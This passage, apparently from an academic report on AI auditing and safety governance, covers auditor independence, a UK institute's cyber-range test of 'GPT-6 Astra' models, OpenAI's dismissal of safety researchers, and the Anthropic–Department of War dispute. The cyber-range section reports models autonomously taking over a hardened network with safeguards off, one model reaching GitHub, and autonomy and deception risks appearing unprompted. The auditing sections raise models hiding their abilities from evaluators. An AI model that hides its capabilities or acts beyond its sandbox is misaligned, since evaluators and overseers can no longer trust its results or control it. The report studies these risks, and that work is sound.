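Under the professional logic, auditors earn authority by showing that they would have reached the same conclusion for any client. To do this, they need shared standards, so that a competent colleague could repeat the work, and rules on conflicts of interest. Brundage and colleagues want auditors' pay not to depend on their findings, lead auditors to own no shares in the company they audit, and people who move between labs and audit firms to wait before working on matters involving their former employer.

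Some independence rules from older professions would be hard to apply to AI auditing. Financial regulators often treat a client that provides more than 10 or 15 percent of an audit firm's fees as a threat to the firm's independence. There are so few frontier labs that a specialist AI auditor might be unable to stay below such a limit. Many of the people who understand the technology own shares in the labs, so barring all shareholders from auditing could leave too few qualified auditors.

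Professional auditors also limit their claims by reporting what they examined, what they left out and how confident they are. If a company withholds information without a good reason, the auditor should draw a negative conclusion. The public often overlooks the limits of an audit and believes a clean one guarantees there was no fraud, when the auditor promised much less. Financial auditors call this the "expectations gap".

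The market rewards auditors for speed and good relations with labs. A lab racing a competitor wants an answer before its launch date, and unless a law requires an audit, it can choose an auditor who will meet that deadline. The auditor wants to be invited back. Even an honest evaluator may soften its wording without any threat from the lab, because early access to the next model depends on the lab's goodwill.

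An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution, tested how much this kind of dependence can matter. These auditors regularly reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues randomly placed some factories under a system in which they could not choose their auditor, a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, and other inspectors rechecked some of the readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate reports. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

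This is strong evidence that self-interest helps explain safety verdicts. The auditors shared a profession and had the same legal limits to apply, but their reports depended on who chose, paid and checked them. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which mattered most. It also applies only loosely to AI. An inspector can remeasure a chimney's emissions, but researchers have no agreed way to remeasure the chance that a model is hiding its abilities. That probably makes it even more important who chooses and pays the auditor, because a second check is less likely to expose a generous judgment.

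Michael Power, a professor of accounting, argued more broadly in *The Audit Society* (1997) that audits often produce comfort more than knowledge. He was writing mainly about Britain, where auditing had spread from company accounts to hospitals, universities and local government. Auditors can't observe most of what an organization does, so they check its systems of control, and the organization responds by making itself easy to audit. One possible result is decoupling, of the kind that technology workers described to Ali and colleagues. Another is what Power called colonization, in which staff reorganize their real work around whatever the auditors look at.

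Management system certification is the clearest AI example of what Power described, because the certifier mostly examines the company's controls. Colonization is a risk for the better audits too. If auditors mainly repeat a lab's tests for cyberattacks and biological weapons, the lab's safety researchers have a reason to perfect those tests and neglect dangers that nobody can yet measure.

Better audits in Gujarat led to cleaner air, which counts against the most pessimistic reading of Power. But inspectors there went back and measured the pollution itself. The closest equivalent for AI would be for an auditor to study what happens to people after an agency starts using a model, which none of the four assurance levels requires.

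### What a UK government institute could say about Astra

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, shows how much test conditions determine what an auditor can conclude. The institute is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Zero Energy is its hardest "cyber range", a simulated company network that a model has to break into on its own. The institute deliberately left a weak route for models to find in earlier ranges, but not in this one. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the institute built the range with the security firm SpecterOps and that the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

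GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had never seen a model do in its ranges.

The AI Security Institute tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off. It explained in writing about a different evaluation that it does this to assess a model's maximum capability. Zero Energy had no internet connection, but the institute allowed internet access in the other evaluation, and a model reached the developer platform GitHub. The institute saw risks of autonomy and deception appear in the real world without specifically prompting for them. An auditor's choice of test conditions can therefore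 create a risk as well as help measure one.

Other conditions made the attack easier. As Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains, the network had automated defenses but no security team watching it, so the test can't show whether Astra would escape notice on a live network. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended. They had no passwords, but they started roughly where an attacker would be after getting a foothold. The test is therefore good evidence that Astra can take over a hardened network from the inside, but much weaker evidence that it can break in from outside. The institute plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

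Because of some test conditions, the results may understate what the models can do. The institute called them "a floor, not a ceiling" and noted that even Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompts. The network was also smaller than most real ones and had no cloud services or real users, so an attacker had fewer ways in but also less to search.

The value of the finding depends on who is using it. OpenAI had rated both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity based on what they can do, and the institute considers that its results support the rating. Testing without safeguards was the right way to assess those capabilities. But a health department deciding whether its staff may use Astra would want to know how the public version behaves, and the results provide no direct evidence of this. The finding is still relevant to the department's security team, because an attacker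 might one day have a model this capable without the safeguards.

From November 10 to 13, the institute also tested a version that OpenAI had not yet released. According to Thesis9, OpenAI told *The Guardian* that it then launched the model with tighter safeguards for riskier cybersecurity requests. The institute published its report about two weeks after the launch, so the first customers had to decide without it. Much of the attention then went to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes, about a third of the median time. Some coverage contrasted this with five months of human work, which was the time the institute took to build the range, not the time a human attacker would need.

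Results from Irregular, a private evaluator, look quite different. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39 percent of the company's "Hard" challenges, up from 17 percent for Sol, but none in the category above. The same model passed the institute's hardest test in every completed run. Both evaluators can be right, because they built different tests and gave the model different starting points. Until evaluators share standards, a buyer can't learn much from hearing that a model passed or failed one evaluator's hardest test.

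### The dismissals at OpenAI

An auditor who wants to know more than they can learn from the model has to talk to the lab's staff. In October 2026, a dispute at OpenAI raised the question of what staff may say. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and METR published a detailed report in late August. OpenAI later dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

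OpenAI said it dismissed the three researchers for breaking its rules on handling sensitive information, CBS News reported in *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. The company said an investigation had established the violations and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not describe the information or explain how the researchers had mishandled it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

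The researchers gave a different account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts online. Korbak wrote that he was told he was fired over how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI models can still be monitored. According to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believed that OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. They feared that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals, inside and outside the company, would discourage open disagreement about safety.

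The two accounts could both be partly true. An employee whose job is to help an auditor can still send something the company had forbidden, and a company can enforce a genuine rule more strictly against people who have become inconvenient. Under the corporate logic, management decides what information can be shared outside the company, while the professional logic holds that a researcher owes a fellow expert a frank answer, because an investigation is worth little without one. But OpenAI had an ordinary interest in protecting its secrets and reputation, so the dispute doesn't by itself show that institutional logics shaped it.

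The matter would be easier to settle with a written agreement from before the investigation that stated what staff could tell METR and who had to approve it. If the researchers had stayed within its terms, OpenAI's account would be hard to believe. If they had plainly gone beyond them, the dismissals would look more like an ordinary disciplinary case, though perhaps a harsh one. Brundage and colleagues recommend agreements that spell out what auditors may examine and how they may use it, and protected channels for employees to report that a company is withholding information.

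Whoever is right, the dismissals could make later audits less reliable. Auditors at level 2 interview staff to find out whether a lab's daily practice matches its documents. An employee who has seen colleagues lose their jobs after dealing with an evaluator may answer more cautiously, and the auditor could not easily tell.

### Whom the auditors answer to

Public and private evaluators answer to different parties. The AI Security Institute answers to the British government, so it doesn't have to please paying clients. But governments have interests of their own, such as attracting investment from AI companies or using their models. A public institute can also lack access or capacity, as the institute's unfinished tests of GPT-6 Astra showed. A private evaluator like METR answers to its funders, and to some extent to the labs that decide how much it may see. Brundage and colleagues favor mostly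 private audits under public supervision, partly because governments struggle to hire enough experts and partly to avoid concentrating power over AI in one institution. Zero Energy suggests that a government can build that expertise, at least with a private firm's help.

Auditors, whether public or private, tend to see risk in anything that could make their conclusion wrong, such as a dangerous capability they failed to elicit or a claim without enough evidence. An audit succeeds if another expert could repeat the work and agree with the conclusion. Auditors take responsibility for little beyond that conclusion, since the lab decides whether to fix a problem and the customer decides whether to use the model.

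| | Frontier labs | Government deployers | Third-party auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| What do they treat as a risk? | Mainly capabilities that could cause severe harm and that someone can measure before release | Breaking the law, losing data, failing at the mission and harming citizens; in the US military's strategy, also delay | Dangerous abilities and unsupported claims, within the agreed scope |
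| What do they count as success? | A release they can defend with evidence | A lawful task done under proper authority, though officials often measure speed, use or money recovered | A limited conclusion that another expert could reproduce |
| Who do they think is responsible? | Top management for severe risks on the lab's list; customers for much of what happens in use | Officials, with a different office for each kind of risk | The auditor for the conclusion, the lab for repairs and the customer for the decision to use the model |

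## The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War

A lab and an agency can hold different ideas of safety for years if neither has to accept the other's. In early 2026 the Department of War insisted that Anthropic give up two limits on how the military could use Claude. Anthropic insisted on keeping the limits, which it regarded as safeguards, and the department came to treat the company as a risk to national security.

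### From agreement to ultimatum

Most of the facts are undisputed, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set them out in its ruling of August 27, 2026. American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. By January 2026 Anthropic allowed them some uses that it forbade ordinary customers, including some offensive cyber operations. But its policy for the Department of War always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine rather than a person decides to kill.

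The department worked with the company under these terms. One of its agencies gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 its AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement, worth up to $200 million, to bring AI into the department's work.

That fall the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and make Claude available to the department and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. From early December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. The emails were respectful, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another vendor.

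The argument became public in January. Hegseth's AI strategy made the "any lawful use" clause compulsory, and Amodei published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" against some government uses of AI. Newspapers reported on the negotiations, and Michael and Amodei both expressed concern in their emails about the coverage.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said he had many other vendors that had never raised them. He did not say that Claude was unsafe or insecure. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits, arguing that it was essential to national security.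 Amodei refused publicly on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

### The designations

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline passed, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Department of War. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was directing the department to designate the company a supply chain risk. He also said that military contractors could not do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. Agencies with no national security role complied within days. The Federal Housing Finance Agency, for example, stopped using Claude.

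The written justification came afterwards. Michael finished a four-page memorandum on March 2, and Hegseth signed the formal determinations on March 3. The next day Anthropic received notice that it was a supply chain risk. Michael also emailed the company that day about the latest draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here," but the two sides never signed it.

"Supply chain risk" is a legal category for the danger that someone involved in making or maintaining a product will tamper with it. Hegseth used two laws that include it. Section 3252 of the military code dates from 2010, when Congress worried that a global technology industry left the department open to attack. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 defines the risk more broadly. Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can hear challenges under the 2018 act, so Anthropic sued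 both there and in California on March 9.

### Anthropic's reasoning

Amodei's emails and public statement contain an argument with four premises:

1. Nobody should use a model for a task it cannot do reliably when a mistake would have grave consequences.
2. Anthropic's training and testing showed that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. In mass surveillance, it might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended".
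3. The law would not prevent the harm from surveillance, because legislators had not foreseen what AI makes possible.
4. The company that trained the model understands its failures, so it should put the limits in the contract.

Amodei presented both limits as conclusions about how the model behaves, and wrote that Anthropic was not "second-guessing" the military's expertise. This is convincing for autonomous weapons, because the claim is technical. New evidence could overturn it, and a sufficiently reliable model would remove the reason for the limit. The department tests each version of Claude itself, so it could have responded with its own results, but the ruling does not describe any results that contradicted Anthropic's.

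The case against surveillance depends less on testing. A more capable model would make mass surveillance more thorough, so technical progress would worsen the problem that most worries Anthropic. In his January essay, Amodei warned of "AI-enabled totalitarianism", which is a judgment about politics. Anthropic also told the court that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values". These may be good reasons to refuse a contract, but an official who accepted all of Anthropic's test results could still reject those reasons.

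### The department's reasoning

The department's argument, assembled from Hegseth's statements, Michael's memorandum and the government's court filings, runs as follows:

1. The law and the elected government decide what the military may do.
2. A vendor that forbids a lawful use takes part of that decision for itself.
3. The vendor trains every new version of the model, and the department cannot fully see inside it, so the vendor could build its own limits into a later version.
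4. Anthropic's behavior made this a realistic danger.
5. The department therefore could not depend on Claude, whether it bought the model directly or through contractors.

Michael originally wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic replied with evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the department has installed it. To change Claude, it has to train a new model, which the department tests before use. The government did not dispute this and argued instead that a future version might contain hidden changes. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

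The whole argument then depended on whether Anthropic was less trustworthy than other vendors. Michael cited Anthropic's criticism of the department in the press and its demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later said the demand came up at a meeting on December 4, where Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. If his account is accurate, this is the department's best evidence, because a commander in a crisis cannot wait for a company to answer a call. However, the call would have relaxed an otherwise absolute prohibition, and the court found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any other role in operations.

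The department's other evidence was an incident in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Media reports linked the operation to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The company suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department before the designation that Anthropic did not object to the use. The record does not show whether the executive's concern was moral, legal or technical.

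A more persuasive version of the argument is that a vendor's objections could change before the next contract or war, not that Anthropic is planning sabotage. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the D.C. Circuit in May that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, likewise objected to the operational uncertainty created when a vendor reserves control over lawful uses of a system the military depends on. This concern is legitimate, but it is a stronger reason to choose another vendor than to impose a government-wide ban.

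### Two laws, two results

The courts reached different results partly because Congress had defined supply chain risk differently in the two laws.

| | Section 3252 | 2018 act |
|---|---|---|
| Court and date | District court in California, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 (2–1) |
| Who might cause the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | Similar acts, but also "manipulate" a product |
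| Does a hostile purpose matter? | Yes | No, according to the majority |
| What the court found about free speech | The government retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism | The government acted on the refusal of a contract term, not on Anthropic's advocacy |
| Result | The court set the designation aside | The designation remains in force |

Judge Rita Lin, who decided the California case, held that section 3252 is about covert acts such as hiding malicious code. Anthropic had stated its terms openly, and the government had no specific reason to believe that it would sabotage its model. Lin wrote that any software vendor could try to slip unwanted functions into an update, so Anthropic differed from other vendors only in having asked questions and publicly explained its refusal.

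She also found that the department had skipped safeguards required by law. Hegseth had to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but his letters contained no such discussion. The department's rules assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while negotiating with Anthropic.

On the free speech claim, Lin relied on what the government said and when it acted. The department had raised no supply chain concern about Anthropic in two years. It made the threat only after the dispute became public, and Trump and Hegseth announced the punishment the day after Amodei's statement. Michael wrote in his memorandum that Anthropic's "risk level escalated" during the negotiations, partly because of what the company told the press. Lin concluded that the government wanted to make an example of Anthropic. She blocked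 agencies from carrying out Trump's order and struck down Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with the company, which the government admitted had no legal basis. But she rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his powers, and left the department free to stop buying Claude by lawful means.

In April, the D.C. Circuit had refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case, an early sign that it weighed the competing interests differently. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in how the department obtains AI during an active conflict.

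In September, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld that designation. They read the 2018 act to cover anyone who may manipulate a product in a way that denies its use. As Bot Mutiny reports, they assumed that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic's lack of a kill switch did not reassure them, because the company shapes Claude's behavior when it trains each new version, and the department cannot keep using models "trapped in amber". The majority also cited the "deeply sobering prospect" that an overly constrained model might shut down and cause a military operation to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

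The two judges accepted that Hegseth had wanted a clean break, without an inquiry into how each contractor used Claude. They also excused the lack of advance notice. Anthropic had received the department's materials on March 19 and asked it to reconsider, and Hegseth had refused on June 3, so the judges thought an earlier hearing would have made no difference.

This reading gives the secretary a lot of discretion. Every frontier lab trains its models to refuse some requests, so every lab manipulates its product in the majority's sense. An official could not tell from the definition alone why Anthropic is a supply chain risk and its competitors are not.

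The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower law. The two courts' findings on motive are harder to reconcile, since both considered Michael's memorandum, but they answered slightly different questions. The majority denied that the department had acted because Anthropic supports more regulation of AI, while Lin found that the government had punished the company for publicly criticizing its demands. Both findings could be true if Hegseth was indifferent to Anthropic's views on regulation but furious that it had taken a contract dispute to the newspapers.

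### The dissent and the petition for rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented in the D.C. Circuit case. The 2018 act uses "manipulate" alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and she argued that these neighboring terms limit its meaning to a deliberately subversive and deceptive act. In her view, Congress had not aimed the law at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

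On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and conflicts with earlier decisions, including Lin's. It also objects that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required. Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

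Some legal commentators think the majority's ruling is vulnerable. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticizes the judges for relying on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling even though Congress had described the threats it had in mind. The petition was still pending on November 20, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case. Morse points to three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favored the executive branch. Until the court acts, Anthropic remains a supply chain risk under only one of the two laws.

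### Who may limit military use?

The two sides agreed on more than their public statements suggest. Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions. Lin held that the department may choose its vendors, and Thayer, who defends the department, grants that a company may refuse to do business with the government. The two sides disagreed about whether a company may set conditions when it sells to the military, and about what the government may do if the company won't drop them.

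Hegseth called Anthropic's conditions a bid for "veto power". How accurate that is depends on whether the department can get a similar model without those limits from other labs. If it can, Anthropic can withhold Claude but cannot stop an operation, so Hegseth's remark that he had many other vendors weakens his complaint. If every capable lab insisted on the same limits, a few private companies would be setting military policy. In February, the department was somewhere between these cases. It had other vendors, but it needed up to six months to remove Claude, and during that time it still depended on a company it said it could not trust.

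A vendor that refuses a contract term normally risks losing only that contract, but Anthropic estimated that the combined measures would cost it between half and all of its defense-related revenue and reduce its total 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. More than a hundred business customers also told the company they were worried about being associated with it. A lab that expects such consequences has a reason to keep quiet about a use its model handles badly, and the department would then lose information it needs to use the model safely.

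### How much do institutional logics explain?

The dispute fits the theory of institutional logics in one important respect. Anthropic considered the contract terms a safeguard, the department considered them a hazard, and each side relied on a different source of authority. Amodei appealed to testing and to his and his colleagues' purpose in founding the company. Hegseth appealed to the commander in chief and the American people, whom he contrasted with "unelected tech executives". More test results would probably not have persuaded Hegseth, since he had not challenged the ones he was given, and his mandate was not evidence to Anthropic that Claude was reliable.

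The reaction of other AI workers also fits the idea that a professional logic crosses company boundaries, since such a logic would likely lead some employees to side with a competitor against their own firm's commercial interest. OpenAI announced its own deal with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic. Yet employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. In the California case, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about the technology's dangers.

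But the department had worked with Anthropic for two years under the same limits. The security clearance is weak evidence against the theory, because officials who decide whether a company can keep secrets do not need to consider its usage policy. The July 2025 agreement is stronger evidence, because the department awarded it while the limits applied. Over the next six months, the department's leaders decided that vendors should no longer set conditions, although the state logic had not changed. As in the Danish police, officials could use the same logic to justify opposite policies.

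Hegseth's comment that the concerns were "understandable" is a further difficulty for the theory, because it suggests that he understood Anthropic's reasons but rejected its right to act on them. The theory can accommodate this, since logics differ partly in how they treat authority, but the comment rules out the simpler explanation that the two sides could not understand each other. Michael's email of March 4 also suggests that they could, since people with truly incompatible assumptions would be unlikely to come "very close" to an agreed text.

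OpenAI's deal shows that labs with similar mixtures of institutional logics can reach different decisions. OpenAI and Anthropic have similar professional and commercial commitments. Both have safety researchers, investors and published rules on dangerous capabilities, but only OpenAI reached an agreement. Amodei told his staff that the "safety layer" in that agreement was "safety theater".

Institutional logics therefore explain fairly well which reasons each side offered and why those reasons failed to persuade the other. They do much less to explain why the conflict began when it did or why the government responded so severely.

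### Retaliation and commercial advantage

Political retaliation better explains the severity of the government's response. If the department had only wanted unrestricted AI, it could have ended its agreement with Anthropic, which had offered to help with the change. It would not have needed to keep Claude out of a housing agency or forbid contractors from using it for unrelated work. The government's later behavior also makes the stated fear of sabotage hard to believe. By April, officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model with advanced cybersecurity abilities, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency had begun deploying it.

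The government can reasonably reply that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without penalty, and that the designation came only after it refused the contract term. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) shows that the court's April order also described the refusal as the impetus for the determination under the 2018 act. On this evidence, it is likely that the refusal explains why the relationship ended, and that anger at the public criticism explains much of what the government did beyond ending it. An interest in disciplining other vendors could also explain those further actions, and is hard to separate from anger because a public punishment serves both.

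Anthropic also stood to gain from the dispute, because it sells itself as a careful company and standing up to the Pentagon advertised that. In discussing the company's model releases, Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* expresses sympathy for cynics who regard Anthropic's warnings as marketing. Michael similarly accused Anthropic of exploiting the negotiations for public relations. The government told the court that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring of 2026, but Lin gave this little weight because her preliminary order had already blocked the government's measures in March.

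Commercial positioning does not explain the limits themselves very well. Anthropic had included them in its policy for the department well before the public dispute, and defended them in private emails for weeks before newspapers covered it. Keeping them then put billions of dollars at risk ahead of a planned stock market listing. Publicity may have made it harder to back down in February, since abandoning the limits under a public ultimatum would have badly hurt a company known for its principles. Anthropic also gave up most of its other restrictions when the department asked, so commercial pressure seems to have influenced how much it conceded, but not to have determined which limits it refused to drop.

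The department's treatment of another lab could help separate these explanations, if that lab kept the same two limits but never criticized the government in public. If Hegseth designated that lab as well, the objection to private limits on lawful operations would look like a genuine policy, which would strengthen the case for a state logic. If the department quietly accepted the lab's terms, as it did with Anthropic in 2025, retaliation would be the better explanation for what happened in 2026.

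## How hybrid organizations handle conflicting logics

Anthropic and the Department of War could stop working together and each keep its own idea of safety. People inside a hybrid organization rarely have that option, because the colleagues they disagree with share their budget and leaders. Much of the research on how they cope concerns social enterprises, which sell goods or services to pay for a social mission, though some covers hospitals and a court.

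### When two logics cause trouble

An organization can follow more than one logic without much conflict. Researchers had reached contradictory conclusions about this, and Besharov and Smith (2014) proposed a framework to explain why in *Multiple Institutional Logics in Organizations*. Its two dimensions are centrality and compatibility. Centrality is the degree to which people treat several logics as equally valid and relevant to the organization's work. It is low when one logic guides the core work and the others are peripheral. Compatibility is the degree to which the logics imply consistent actions.

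Together the dimensions give four types. The examples below are hypothetical and concern a benefits office choosing an AI tool to summarize applications.

| Type | Centrality | Compatibility | Predicted conflict | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contested | High | Low | Extensive | Cost targets and caseworkers' standards both guide the choice, and they favor different tools |
| Estranged | Low | Low | Moderate | Cost targets guide the choice, and the caseworkers would have preferred another tool |
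| Aligned | High | High | Minimal | Both guide the choice, and they favor the same tool |
| Dominant | Low | High | None | Cost targets guide the choice, and the caseworkers happen to agree |

Both dimensions vary by degree, so an organization can fall between types. It can also move from one type to another, for example by hiring more people who hold a neglected logic.

The framework predicts how much people will fight but not how well they will decide. An office may be peaceful because the people who would object have no influence. *Centrality and compatibility of institutional logics when introducing value-based reimbursement* (Eriksson, Levin and Nedlund, 2021) describes something like this in Swedish spine surgery. In 2013 the Stockholm region began paying private clinics a fixed sum to cover each operation and a year of related care, including rehabilitation. The clinics could earn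 a further payment that depended on how patients rated their pain a year later. The researchers interviewed 34 people at the four clinics in the program.

Surgeons had helped design the new contract and had a place in management at every clinic, while physiotherapists had neither advantage. Some clinics told physiotherapists not to refer patients to physiotherapists elsewhere, because the clinic would have to pay. The contract called for different professions to assess each patient together, but the region did not penalize clinics that ignored this. Nurses mostly supported the surgeons' priorities, so the clinics look like Besharov and Smith's "dominant" type from the nurses' position and their "estranged" type from the physiotherapists' position. Interviews cannot show whether patients recovered less well, but managers said the payment for results was too small to matter, which left clinics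 with a strong incentive to minimize care after discharge.

The types can be hard to tell apart in practice. Varpio, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of the Conceptualization, Operationalization, and Institutional Recognition*, reviewed 130 articles about scholarship on teaching in American schools for health professions. Of the 58 that discussed promotion and tenure, 40 warned that promotion committees gave this work limited recognition. The reviewers thought these schools might be estranged or contested, depending on whether the schools regarded such scholarship as central. If an analyst chose between the two types by looking at how much people quarreled, the framework would explain nothing, for the reason Alvesson and his colleagues gave in their charge of circularity.

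### Decoupling and compromise

*Inside the hybrid organization* (Pache and Santos, 2010) compares several ways that French work-integration enterprises respond to conflicting logics. These companies hire long-term unemployed people for up to two years, train them and sell what they produce. They earn an average of 80 percent of their revenue from customers and receive a state subsidy for each person they hire. Officials and social workers expect them to follow a social welfare logic, while clients and industrial partners expect a commercial one.

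Pache and Santos chose four enterprises that had expanded across the country, two in recycling and two in temporary employment. Each pair included one enterprise founded by a social organization and one founded by a large company. The researchers conducted 62 interviews and compared ten practices at each enterprise, including its legal form, its ownership, what it did with profits and how closely its local sites had to follow central procedures.

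Earlier theory suggested that hybrid organizations would often decouple formal policy from daily work. SOCYCLE, a recycling enterprise, issued rigorous standard procedures that its local sites did not follow. Decoupling can prevent conflict between outsiders who demand a practice and staff who resist it. But the organization has to keep up the pretense, and it is more likely to be found out when it deals with the same officials and partners year after year.

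For an organization, decoupling fails when somebody finds out. If the decoupled practice is a safeguard, it has failed outsiders long before then, because they have been relying on protection that does not exist. A company that decouples its monitoring of an AI system may therefore be more dangerous if it is never caught, since people will keep relying on the monitoring.

Compromise means partly satisfying both logics within a single practice. TEMPORG, a temporary employment enterprise, gave nonprofit shareholders 59 percent of its ownership and private investors 41 percent. Its leaders then had to spend time calming tensions between owners with different goals. SOCYCLE ran some sites as nonprofits and others as businesses, so it had to meet two sets of legal and administrative requirements. ESSEC Knowledge's *Multiple Logics, One Goal?*, a summary from the business school where Pache works,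 warns that both decoupling and compromise can end up "pleasing nobody" once stakeholders look closely.

A compromise on safety can also be worse than either side's position. Suppose an agency's evaluators want three months to test a model and the managers want to skip testing. A two-week test might miss rare errors but still let the managers say later that the agency had tested the model.

### Selective coupling

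In 30 of the 40 cases, the French enterprises adopted a practice intact from one logic or the other, which Pache and Santos later called selective coupling. Seven of the remaining cases were compromises and three were decoupling. SOCYCLE, for instance, adopted the commercial logic's strong national brand and central monitoring, along with the social welfare logic's local volunteer boards and rule that profits went back into the mission. The pattern was stable, since about 80 percent of the practices in use in 2007 dated from the early period of expansion.

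Pache and Santos argue that selective coupling is easier than the alternatives because nobody has to invent a new practice or pretend to follow an existing one. Each outside group also sees some practices that it fully recognizes. For example, a bank lending to SOCYCLE could look at the central controls, and a city official could sit on the local board.

The enterprises' origins affected their mix of practices in an unexpected way. TEMPORG, which came from the social sector, adopted mostly commercial practices, while WORK&CO, created by a multinational employment agency, adopted mostly social ones. Social workers and officials had suspected WORK&CO of entering the field to make money, and one of its staff called this response a "chameleon tactic". The published version of the study, *Inside the hybrid organization* (2013), concludes that hybrids lacking legitimacy may manipulate the available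 templates to gain acceptance.

WORK&CO's motives were therefore strategic, but it carried out most of the practices it adopted, so it was not simply exploiting the social welfare logic. An AI company that hires outside testers because it isn't trusted may still learn something useful from them.

Pache and Santos offer stronger evidence that selective coupling happens than that it works. All four enterprises they studied had lasted more than 11 years and were much larger than average. SOCYCLE employed 800 people on its integration program, while the average recycling enterprise had the equivalent of 15 full-time employees. But Pache and Santos had looked for enterprises that were trying to reach a national scale, and none of the four relied mainly on decoupling or compromise, so the study had no unsuccessful strategy for comparison. Their counts are also inconsistent in places. They credit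 BUSITECH, the other recycling enterprise, with seven intact practices in one passage and imply ten in another.

The state also made selective coupling easier. Everyone the researchers interviewed agreed that the purpose of these enterprises was to get unemployed people back into work. The state accredited only enterprises that accepted this purpose, and its employment agency checked whom they hired. The enterprises therefore had to resolve conflicts about means but not ends. Raynard (2016), in *Deconstructing Complexity*, argues more generally that field-wide settlements can reduce tensions before any single organization has to deal with them.

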